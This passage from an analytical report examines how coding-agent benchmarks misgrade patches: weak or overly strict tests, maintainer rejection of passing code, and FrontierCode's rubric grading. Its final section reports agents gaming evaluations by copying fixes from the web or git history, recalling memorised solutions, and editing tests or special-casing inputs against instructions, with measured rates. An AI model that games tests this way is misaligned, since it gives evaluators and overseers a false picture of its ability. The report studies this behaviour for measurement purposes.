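*Probe to Generate* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also starts from altered versions of the reference patch, which it calls variants. Some come from fixed rules, such as replacing "and" with "or", and a language model writes the others. In 77% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, at least one wrong variant passed all the original tests. The tests for those tasks can therefore miss errors, but an agent might never submit a patch with the errors they miss.

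In another Django task, an incorrect patch by an agent named Trae passed the developers' test. The issue changed the format of the text that a function called `escape()` produces. A second function, `urlize()`, has to undo that formatting before it can process web addresses, so the reference patch updated both. Trae updated only `escape()`, and the developers' test checked only that function's output. Trae's patch fails Li and colleagues' new test, which sends text through both functions and checks the final web address.

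Their method produced new tests for 211 tasks and lowered the resolve rates of ten leading agents by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points. When they ran UTBoost on the same agents' patches, it rejected 129, while their own method rejected 329. Only 14 patches were on both lists. Each method missed most of what the other caught, so there may well be more wrong patches than either one found.

| Study | Passing patches examined | Share found wrong | Average fall in resolve rate |
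|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | from 3 agents | about 11% (estimate) | about 6 points |
| Yu and colleagues, SWE-ABS | 11,041 from 30 agents | 19.8% | 14.6 points |
| Li and colleagues | about 3,850 from 10 agents | 8.5% | 6.6 points |

These shares estimate different quantities. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, review 33 studies of patch testing and decline to pool their error rates, because the studies examine different patches using different procedures. Wang and colleagues counted a sampled patch as wrong only if they were certain, whereas SWE-ABS counts every patch that fails one of its new tests. Still, all three studies use SWE-bench Verified, and together they suggest that roughly one in ten passing patches is wrong, and perhaps as many as one in five. None of them counts working patches that a maintainer would reject for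 other reasons.

### Right patches that fail

False negatives, or correct patches that fail the tests, are harder to find than false positives. A single bad output can show that a passing patch is wrong. When a patch fails, someone has to decide whether the task required what the test checked, and the task description is usually informal.

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to reduce this problem. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, and only 500 made it into the new benchmark. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. The audit covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 didn't solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed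 each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported.

The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow because they required a particular way of writing the fix. In 18.8%, they were too wide because they checked for features the description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

A task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, had tests that were too narrow. The issue was a request for a diagram generator to take account of type hints, which state what kind of value a variable holds. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so an agent that picks any other name fails them all. A SymPy task had tests that were too wide. They covered all three of the separate issues with one function that the human fix resolved, but the task description included only one.

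The 59.4% figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI audited only tasks that a model often failed, where faulty tests are likely to be concentrated. It amounts to 82 tasks, or at least 16.4% of the 500, since nobody audited the other 362. An agent that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, barely more than the best score at the time. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark, partly because models had also memorised some of the solutions, and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

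An earlier estimate was much lower. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI, estimated that 5% to 10% of tasks were faulty. They took the five best entries on the leaderboard, inspected 40 of the tasks that none of them had solved, and found 14 invalid. They applied the same rate to all the unsolved tasks and estimated that about 6% of the benchmark was invalid. Including the tasks that only one or two entries had solved raised the estimate to 10%.

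Brand and Denain meant their estimate as an upper bound and counted doubtful cases as faults, so lenient judging can't explain why OpenAI found more faults. OpenAI had more reviewers per task and examined 138 tasks, while Brand and Denain examined 40 and assumed that the tasks most agents solve are sound. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and lists the range of 5% to 10% as a previous estimate.

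OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro after about five months. The best score on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, this time screening every public task. An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken.

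The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents with access to the repository ran the tests and studied why models had failed. They repeated this several times for each task, and a researcher made the final decision. This review put the number of broken tasks at 200, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five engineers formed their own opinion of each task before seeing the filter's analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30%.

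The audit lists four kinds of fault:

- Overly strict tests require details of the code that the instructions don't specify.
- Underspecified instructions leave out a requirement that the hidden tests enforce and that an agent couldn't reasonably infer.
- Low-coverage tests check too little, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- Misleading instructions point to the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

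Low-coverage tests produce false positives, while the other three faults mostly cause good solutions to fail, so the 30% isn't a false negative rate. Scores can also exceed 70%, and the best is 80.3%, because agents can pass low-coverage tasks more easily than they should and sometimes guess or remember what an overly strict test requires. The two reviews disagreed most about low coverage. The engineers chose it as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so both counts may be too low.

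Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, got similar results without new human review. They gave two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. Where earlier evidence had settled the question, this method caught 89% of the tasks with overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. These were clear cases, so the method may do worse on borderline ones.

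The two models flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. One flagged task is to stop a date field in Django from crashing when someone submits an enormous year. The test requires the exact output "0-0-0", which doesn't appear in the issue. On average, the 30 leading entries on Verified solved 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

### What the errors do to a score

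For this calculation, the false positive rate is the share of an agent's wrong patches that the tests accept, and the false negative rate is the share of its right patches that they reject. The score then follows from these two rates and the share of tasks that the agent really solves:

```
measured score = true rate × (1 − false negative rate)
               + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate
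```

Suppose an agent really solves 60% of the tasks, with a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%. It gets credit for 0.60 × 0.90 = 54% of the tasks through right patches and 0.40 × 0.05 = 2% through wrong ones, and it scores 56%. Another agent solves only 55%, with rates of 20% and 5%:

| True rate | False positive rate | False negative rate | Credit for right patches | Credit for wrong patches | Measured score |
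|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 10% | 54% | 2% | 56% |
| 55% | 20% | 5% | 52% | 9% | 61% |

The weaker agent comes out five points ahead. This can happen even when both agents take the same tests, because the error rates also depend on the kind of patches an agent writes. Tests will accept more wrong patches from an agent that tends to fix only the example in the issue, and reject more correct patches from one that structures its code differently from the maintainers. In SWE-ABS, the stronger tests lowered the leading agent's score by 16.6 points but the runner-up's by only 12.0, which moved the runner-up into first place.

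If the two error rates were the same for every agent, the order would stay correct but the gaps would shrink. Subtracting one agent's score from another's gives:

```
measured gap = true gap × (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)
```

With a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 5%, a true gap of 10 points would appear as 8.5.

The SWE-bench studies report the share of passing patches that are wrong, while these formulas use the share of wrong patches that pass, so the studies' percentages can't be used directly in the formulas. For example, the top agent in SWE-ABS passed 78.8 of every 100 tasks with the original tests and 62.2 with the stronger ones, so 16.6 of its passing patches were wrong, or 21% of those that passed. But if 62.2% is its true success rate, it wrote 37.8 wrong patches per 100 tasks, and 16.6 of them passed the original tests, a false positive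 rate of 44%.

The company Datacurve estimated both error rates for the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, VentureBeat reports. It ran ten model configurations three times on 30 random tasks and had a language model judge whether each patch solved the problem. Going by those judgments, the benchmark's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The same procedure on the DeepSWE benchmark gave 0.3% and 1.1%. If the 8.5% is a share of wrong patches and the 24% a share of correct ones, an agent that actually solves 60% of SWE-bench Pro tasks would score about 49%.

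But the 24% false negative rate can't hold for every model across the whole benchmark. At that rate, an agent that solved every task would score 76%, and the best model scored 80.3% in OpenAI's second audit. The 30 tasks may have been worse than average, or the best models may be better at producing what the tests expect. The language model used as the judge could also have made mistakes.

### Why stronger tests can reject good patches

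A patch has to pass every test, so adding a test can turn a pass into a failure but never the reverse. Extra tests can therefore catch more wrong patches, but they can also reject more correct ones. The size of each effect depends on whether the new tests check something the task requires.

For the median function, a test that checks that `[4, 1, 3, 2]` gives 2.5 would reject patch D without rejecting any correct patch. A test for the empty list is riskier, because patches A and C raise different errors there. If a tool copies its expected results from the reference, its test might accept only patch A's error, and patch C would fail.

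This happened with SWE-ABS, even though its pipeline includes a step that looks for tests tied too closely to the reference patch and rewrites them. When the researchers checked all 500 tasks by hand, they still found such tests in 53 tasks and had to correct them. They call this a false negative rate of 10.6%, but it is the share of tasks with faulty tests. The share of correct patches that those tests would have rejected could be quite different. Excluding the 53 tasks lowers the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683, which is about 15% of those that had passed.

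Li and colleagues tried to catch such tests automatically. They rewrote the reference patch in ways that don't change its behaviour, such as renaming variables or turning one kind of loop into another, and discarded any new test that failed on a rewritten version. A language model then screened the remaining tests. Together these checks removed 23% of the candidate tests. Li and colleagues examined 66 of the patches that the final tests rejected and reported only one ambiguous case. However, a rewritten patch keeps the reference's basic design, so checking tests against it could miss a test that rejects a fix with a different design.

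Loosening tests has the opposite risk of letting incorrect patches pass. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 relax the overly strict tests in Verified. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests of flagged tasks, 61% passed the relaxed versions. But a weaker test lets more patches through whether or not the original was unfair. To measure that effect, they had the model loosen one requirement in each of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of 417 failed patches then passed. Most of the patches that passed came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches the researchers read had fixed the reported case but missed a related one, so the original tests had correctly failed them.

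Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat their correction as an upper limit. If every patch that passed the relaxed tests were correct, the 30 leading entries would each gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks, with a median of 45, or 9 percentage points. SWE-ABS used stronger tests on the same benchmark, which lowered the scores of 30 leading agents by an average of 14.6 points. The two errors partly cancel out in an average score, but the ranking is still unreliable. All 30 agents changed rank under the stronger tests, and 28 of the 30 entries did under the relaxed ones.

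Benchmark makers can also keep a strict test and add the missing requirement to the task description. This tells agents what the test expects without making it easier for wrong patches to pass. SWE-bench Pro already does this with lists of requirements and interfaces, but the lists evidently omit many details, since Aggarwal and Hu's judges read them and still flagged about a third of the tasks.

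## Would a maintainer accept the code that passes?

At best, tests show that a patch works. Maintainers also have to read the code later, build on it and fix it, so they may send back a patch that passes every test. METR measured how often this happens by asking maintainers to review patches that agents wrote for SWE-bench Verified.

### METR's maintainer study

METR recruited four active maintainers, two from the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one from the documentation tool Sphinx and one from the testing tool pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

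The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches, of which 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR included the other 31, which had failed, to see whether the tests had rejected good patches. That had happened on only one of the 27 issues those 31 patches covered, so in its main analysis METR assumed that a maintainer would reject every patch that failed the tests.

The maintainers saw each patch as a GitHub pull request to a private copy of the project, restored to its state at the time. METR didn't tell them whether a person or a model had written it. They either accepted the patch or requested changes and gave their main reason for the request. METR made two allowances for the agents. It removed leftover debugging files, and it asked the maintainers to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write any.

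Maintainers don't always agree with each other, or with decisions their project made years ago. To measure this, METR also had them review 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these patches, but they rated about 85% as at least 80% of the way to being mergeable, so most of the ones they rejected were close.

If reviewers turn down a third of the patches that their own projects merged, then some of the agents' rejections are probably noise too. METR therefore divides by the human rate:

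```
adjusted merge rate = share of the model's patches accepted
                      / share of human patches accepted
```

A model with 34% of its patches accepted gets a score of 50% (0.34 / 0.68). The test scores need no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

Five models attempted 95 tasks each, and 265 of the 475 attempts (56%) passed the tests. The unadjusted merge rate was 34.9 percentage points lower, at about 21%. Dividing that by 0.68 to allow for noise gives 31%, about 25 points below the test score. METR reports an adjusted gap of 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would turn down roughly half of the patches that pass.

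That standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%, which comes from only 47 reviews. The true figure could plausibly be between 55% and 81%. The gap would then be about 18 to 30 points, which is large at either end. Missing final touches don't fully explain the gap either. When METR counted a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable, the models still scored about half as well as they did on the tests.

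The evidence that the gap is widening is weaker. Newer models did better on both measures, but the adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5). Without GPT-5, which wasn't the best model on the benchmark when it came out, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1), which is no evidence of a difference. The gap itself appeared in all three projects, but on scikit-learn the merge rate rose faster than the test score.

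### Why the maintainers said no

Some of the rejected patches didn't fix the issue properly or broke other code. Better tests could catch these false positives. Other patches worked but were too verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which no test of behaviour would catch.

The balance between these reasons changed as the models improved. Maintainers accepted many more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly resolving the issue. They accepted few more from Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 wrote a patch whose only fault was code quality. Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

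METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after a review. A patch that a maintainer rejects for its style might need only one more revision, and METR expects better prompts would fix many of these problems. The reviewers also worked without the automatic checks that normally run on a pull request, though they knew the patches had passed tests. The human patches changed only about 17 lines on average, so the result may not hold for bigger jobs.

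The study's newest model is now more than a year old. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) describes a related study at Northwestern University that tested somewhat newer models on 112 security bugs. Many benchmarks for such bugs check only whether the input that used to crash the program still does. The newest of three Claude models stopped the crash about 90% of the time, but its patches passed the tests the maintainers had written for their own fix only about 61% of the time. For one bug in PHP, a patch could stop the crash by raising an error for any unusual input, but this also broke calls that PHP should handle.

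Both of those figures come from tests, so they don't measure whether maintainers would like the code. But the study supports METR's point about prompts. Telling the agents how to build and test the C and C++ projects raised their success rate there by 20 points.

### Turning a maintainer's judgement into a grader

METR's method needs fresh reviews for every new model. Cognition's FrontierCode, launched in June 2026, was meant to avoid this by having maintainers write down their standards once so that software could apply them to any patch. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. The agent gets a short description of the job, about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, and the project's rules on tests, formatting and style. So unlike the agents in METR's study, it is told that the maintainers expect tests.

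FrontierCode covers six aspects of a patch:

| Aspect | Question | Main method |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural correctness | Does it solve the problem? | Hidden tests, which a model may adapt |
| Regression safety | Does it break anything that worked? | A command that must finish without an error |
| Mechanical cleanliness | Does it pass the project's build, formatting and style checks? | A command that must finish without an error |
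| Test correctness | Do the agent's own tests capture the desired behaviour? | Running them on the unfixed code |
| Scope | Does it change only what it needs to? | Limits on files, size and location |
| Code quality | Does it follow the project's conventions, and is it readable? | A model scores it against written instructions |

The agent's own tests must fail on the old code, which reverses the usual rule that tests should pass. Suppose an agent fixes the median function and adds a test that `[1, 2, 3, 4]` gives 2.5. The old function returns 3, so the test fails as it should. A test that `[3, 1, 2]` gives 2 would pass on the old function, so it can't detect the bug. A test that always fails would also fail on the old code, so the check is useful only if the same test passes on the repaired code.

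The scope limits would catch the agent that fixes the median and also renames every variable in the file. A task's author can list files the agent is allowed or forbidden to change, and cap the number of changed lines. For finer limits, such as keeping a change inside one function, a language model checks the patch.

Cognition uses adapted tests when the originals demand a particular name or error message, as the pylint tests did with `get_annotation`. Before the tests run, a language model edits them, or the code around them, to use whatever name the agent chose. This should keep many good patches from being rejected, but the model has to change the name without weakening what the test checks. Aggarwal and Hu's experiment with relaxed tests showed how easily a looser test lets wrong patches through.

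A model grades readability and design by comparing the patch with the maintainer's written instructions, and the patch must reach a minimum score. Cognition prefers ordinary tests for anything a program can check reliably.

The maintainer also marks each criterion as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is something that would stop a merge, which can include slow code or a change that is too broad as well as a bug. Non-blockers cover things a maintainer would prefer but not insist on. The score for one attempt is:

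```
score = 0                                        if any blocker fails
score = weight of criteria met / total weight    otherwise
```

Suppose a task has four blockers weighted 2 each and two non-blockers weighted 1 each. A patch that misses only one non-blocker scores 9/10, but a patch that misses only one blocker scores 0, even though it meets criteria worth 8/10. Cognition also reports a pass rate, the share of attempts that clear every blocker. A model's average score is never higher than its pass rate, because failing patches score 0 and passing patches score at most 1.

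### A patch that works and still fails

One of Cognition's published examples comes from jsonschema, a C++ program that prints warnings in many places. The agent must write a helper called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for every warning. The helper adds the prefix "warning:" and always prints to standard error, the output channel that programs use for problems.

Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the helper, as in this shortened example:

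```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Other schemas may rely on them.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently sent only the first line through the helper and printed the rest directly:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other schemas may rely on them.\n";
```

In C++, `std::cerr` writes to standard error, so both versions print the same text in the same place, and a test that compared the output would accept either. But if someone later changes the helper to write warnings to a log file, the second version will put the first line in the file and still print the rest to standard error. A helper is meant to spare people from searching through the code after such a change. The criterion is a blocker, so Opus 4.8's patch scored zero.

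The maintainer's objection is reasonable, but a zero is a severe grade for it. In a real review, the maintainer would leave a comment and the contributor would probably fix the problem in a few minutes. FrontierCode, like METR's study, is limited because the agent never gets that comment. The zero means that the patch isn't ready to merge, but the work may still have value.

### Scores since June 2026

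FrontierCode launched with 150 tasks. Cognition named the set of the hardest 100 "Main" and the set of the hardest 50 "Diamond". It ran each model five times at every reasoning setting and reported results from the setting with the best average score. Opus 4.8 led with 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on Main and 13.4% on Diamond. GPT-5.5 came second on Diamond with 6.3%.

Those numbers soon went out of date, partly because the benchmark changed. By July, Opus 4.8 had scored 46.5% on Main in the revised version 1.1, according to *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026). The model was the same, so the 12-point rise doesn't show progress in AI.

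In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced a harder version. Its tasks come from 55% more repositories and include security fixes and speed improvements. They have 43% more blockers, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines than in version 1.1. Cognition also put more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the agent should work out for itself. For example, if the description reports a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent should fix both.

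| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

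The best and worst of these models were fewer than 11 points apart on version 1.1. On 2.0 they are almost 28 points apart, with a wide gap after the top two. Newer models have since raised the top score, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 49.1% in November, according to Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade*. Later that month, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) listed Opus 5.5 at 47.3%, Gemini 4 Neon at 46.2% and GPT-6.2 Sol at 43.8%.

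FrontierCode also separates models that score similarly on other coding benchmarks. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2 Flash* (2026) reports that two models from other companies, GLM 5.3 Flash and Muse Spark Open, score 63.4% and 60.0% on DeepSWE, but 14.2% and 6.2% on FrontierCode 2.0. The wider gap on FrontierCode could reflect the quality of their code, but the benchmarks also differ in their tasks and instructions, so the scores alone don't show the cause.

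### How far to trust FrontierCode

Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private so that models can't learn the answers in training, as had happened with SWE-bench Verified. But this means outsiders can't easily check the grading. OpenAI could find the faults in SWE-bench Pro because anyone can read its public tasks and tests. Even Epoch AI takes its FrontierCode scores from Cognition's leaderboard.

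This matters more because Cognition has a stake in the results. It sells a coding agent, Devin, and had annualized revenue of nearly $900 million in September, according to CNA's *Cognition AI raises $2 billion at $48 billion valuation*. It also trains its own models and advertises them with FrontierCode scores. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opens with the model's score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1.

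The scores don't suggest crude favouritism. Other companies' models have always held the top places, and SWE-2 dropped from third to sixth among the eight models in the table when Cognition released FrontierCode 2.0. But Cognition's models could have a subtler advantage. Pan and colleagues, who work at Cognition, write that the company applies its principles of good software engineering both in FrontierCode and in training its models. SWE-2.1, released four weeks after FrontierCode 2.0, scored 41.3% on that version, compared with 19.9% for Kimi K3.1. Kimi K3.1 led by 59.7% to 50.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.1, which tests command-line work. SWE-2.1 led on the other three benchmarks in that comparison, but by smaller margins than on FrontierCode. Cognition may have taught its model to write code that maintainers like, to write what Cognition's own graders look for, or both, and it isn't possible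 to tell which from those graders' scores.

Cognition's best-known claim for FrontierCode is an 81% reduction in grading errors, but it describes this reduction in two different ways. In one place, it claims an 81% lower rate of false positives than on SWE-bench Pro. In another, it claims an 81% reduction in all misclassifications, which would include false negatives, compared with other leading benchmarks. Cognition made the measurement itself. Datacurve estimated that SWE-bench Pro accepts wrong solutions 8.5% of the time, so an 81% lower rate would be about 1.6%. That would be a good result if confirmed, but SWE-bench Pro is an easy benchmark to beat on this measure, given how many faults OpenAI found in it.

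Differences in taste are harder to deal with. METR's maintainers turned down about a third of the patches that their own projects had merged, so maintainers may disagree about which problems should block a merge. At Cognition, each rubric's author tries to get a passing score with a lazy or wrong solution, then writes a valid solution of a different design to see whether it fails. The author must also write four solutions of different quality and confirm that their scores are spread out, and a Cognition researcher reviews every task. These checks can show that a rubric is too lenient, too rigid or too coarse, but not whether a second maintainer of the same project would choose the same blockers.

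The benchmark may also be stricter than the projects it comes from. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change the project merged, up from 60% in the first version. Cognition says its reviews often found overlooked cases in the merged code, and one automated audit found a security hole, which the company reported to the maintainers. Correcting such errors improves the reference solutions, but it also means that the benchmark, which is meant to test whether maintainers would merge a change, might fail some changes they did merge.

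A human baseline like METR's would make FrontierCode scores easier to interpret. A score of 45% would be fairly close to human performance if experienced contributors scored 60% under the same rules, but far below it if they scored 95%. Until someone measures that, FrontierCode is better for comparing models than for estimating what share of an agent's patches a project would accept.

METR's maintainer reviews and FrontierCode's rubrics are both outcome-based because they apply to the finished patch, though they use a broader standard than passing tests. The tests an agent writes are also part of what it submits. Whether a reviewer would judge better after seeing the trajectory is a separate question.

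FrontierCode 1.1 makes one exception by giving zero to any run flagged for consulting a source that contains the solution, according to Epoch AI. Agents may use the internet for other purposes. Graders can't tell from the patch alone whether an agent looked up the solution, because a copy of the maintainers' own fix could meet every criterion in the rubric.

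## Can an agent pass without solving the task?

FrontierCode's rule against consulting solutions addresses a problem that better tests can't fix. An agent that submits patch A for the median function may have copied it or remembered it from training. Another agent might also pass the maintainer's test by writing code that returns 2.5 for the list `[1, 2, 3, 4]` and leaves the bug in place for every other list. Both agents pass, but neither result is good evidence that the agent can fix a bug nobody has fixed before.

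### Remembering the fix

Most repository benchmarks use public code, which AI companies also train on, so a model may have seen a task's solution before being tested on it. OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one Django task require an `edit_only` parameter, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's chain of thought mentioned that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

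OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 was given the reference patch and 15 turns to get each model to reveal details of it. For the worst cases, a second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't given the answer away. All three models had memorised at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 reproduced a Django fix from a fragment of the issue, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment in the old code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash produced a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID. These examples don't show how often models can recall a fix, and a model that recalls one when questioned may not have relied on it in a normal run.

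The patch alone is weak evidence of memorisation. The fix that GPT-5.2 reproduced adds only two lines, and a competent programmer could easily write the same two. An agent's use of a name that appears only in the hidden tests is stronger evidence. The trajectory can show memorisation if the model writes down what it remembers, but a model can use a remembered fix without mentioning it.

Another approach is to compare scores on public and private code. In 2025 GPT-5 solved 23.1% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and 14.9% of the private ones, according to Scale Labs, while Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 17.8%. Memorisation could explain part of the difference, but the private tasks may also be harder. OpenAI found fewer and milder cases of memorisation when it probed models about SWE-bench Pro, and no model reproduced a complete patch.

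### Looking up the fix

An agent with internet access can look up the fix instead of remembering it. Even an agent without internet access may be able to find it, because benchmark makers often copy a whole repository and set its files back to an earlier date, which can leave the later fix in the copy's history.

In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an audit by Cursor, which makes a coding agent. A model read the trajectories of 731 Claude Opus 4.8 runs on SWE-bench Pro without seeing whether the runs had passed. Opus 4.8 found the fix on the public web and reproduced it almost exactly in 57% of the runs, and took it from the repository's history in 9%. It retrieved the fix in 63% of the successful runs.

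Cursor then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the benchmark again. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. In the audit, retrieved fixes had accounted for about 55 of Opus 4.8's 87 points, but it lost only 14 points without them. It could apparently solve about three quarters of those tasks by itself, so a trajectory in which an agent copies a fix doesn't prove that it needed to.

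The effect also varies between studies. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point in Cursor's runs, but in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026), the same model fell from 57.45% to 50.58% on SWE-bench Pro once the later history was removed. It had opened the reference fix in only 4.67% of the tasks, so some of that 6.87-point fall may be noise. The studies used different harnesses, and Jain notes that instructions matter too, because agents looked for the answer more often when told to keep working without stopping.

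Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas* had the same problem. One part of the benchmark has 90 tasks in which agents write missing tests for projects from SWE-bench Pro. On 28 July 2026, Scale announced that frontier models such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 had started looking up the projects' own fixes, and that it had changed the dataset to prevent this. It didn't say how often this happened. Scale had picked projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code, but a licence doesn't stop an agent from reading the code during a run.

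Sometimes the patch is enough to expose copying. In a case from *SWE-Journey* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol had to write a module for managing user accounts on network switches. It found the published module, copied it and passed all three fail-to-pass tests. The two files were identical, which is strong evidence of copying, but only the trajectory could show that the model had looked the module up rather than remembered it. On another task, the same model used related code in the plotting library Matplotlib as a guide for a new feature. Programmers often do this, and whether it counts as cheating depends on what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

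### Satisfying the tests instead of the instructions

An agent that can see the tests can write code that passes them without solving the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often this happens by giving agents tests that contradict the instructions. For the median function, the issue would still specify the average of the two middle values, but the test might require `[1, 2, 3, 4]` to give 7. No solution that follows the instructions can pass, so the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

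They adapted 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter problems from another benchmark, LiveCodeBench. Each task has two versions. One changes a single expected value in the tests, as in the median example, and the other adds a check that contradicts an existing one. The agents could edit the tests but were instructed not to, and to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a single changed value and on 54% of those with contradictory checks. It cheated on only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench problems with a changed value. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory checks. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used more varied methods, including writing code that treated the test's input as a special case.

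A careful reader can often spot this kind of cheating because the special case or edited test is visible in the patch, but the usual grader doesn't check for either. agnitripathi's *Your coding agent can cheat on its tests* describes an agent that correctly fixed a bug in conan, a package manager, but also rewrote a test to match its own code. The benchmark restored the original test before grading, as it should, and recorded an ordinary pass. Three of the four passing runs in this very small sample included edited tests. An edit doesn't prove cheating, though, because maintainers expect contributors to update tests when behaviour changes.

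The ImpossibleBench rates depend heavily on the instructions. On the contradictory LiveCodeBench problems, stricter wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, letting the agent end the run by flagging the problem for a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%, but reduced Opus 4.1's rate much less.

Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *CheatBench* that an agent may reasonably treat a contradictory test as a mistake, repair it and tell the user. Their own tasks appear possible, make clear that the user expects honest work, and leave an opportunity to cheat. They cover newer models, but their software category measures whether an agent seeks out the existing fix, so the results aren't an update of ImpossibleBench. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol never sought it out, while Claude Fable 5.1 did on 10% of the tasks, Kimi K3 on 53% and DeepSeek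 V4 Pro on 68%. A low rate in this category is weak evidence of how an agent behaves on other work, since GPT-6 Sol's cheating rate averaged 72% across all ten of CheatBench's categories.

### Taking the answer away

Hiding the tests cut cheating on ImpossibleBench to almost zero, but agents also solved fewer of the ordinary tasks. Giving agents read-only access to the tests restored their performance, but they could still write special cases for the tests.

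For lookup and memory, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, compared several remedies on the same models. They used SWE-bench Multilingual, which consists of past public fixes, and DeepSWE, whose tasks are original. They removed later history from both. Some runs had internet access and some didn't, and some included an instruction to work out the solution independently. Three models judged every trajectory by majority vote. These are the results for Qwen3.8-Flash-Next:

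| Benchmark | Internet | Told to work independently | Resolve rate | Runs with a shortcut attempt | Runs resolved with a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual | yes | no | 89.6% | 90.1% | 72.1% |
| Multilingual | no | no | 76.9% | 91.0% | 26.3% |
| Multilingual | yes | yes | 76.9% | 13.8% | 5.7% |
| Multilingual | no | yes | 79.0% | 13.2% | 6.6% |
| DeepSWE | yes | no | 62.2% | 74.6% | 3.8% |
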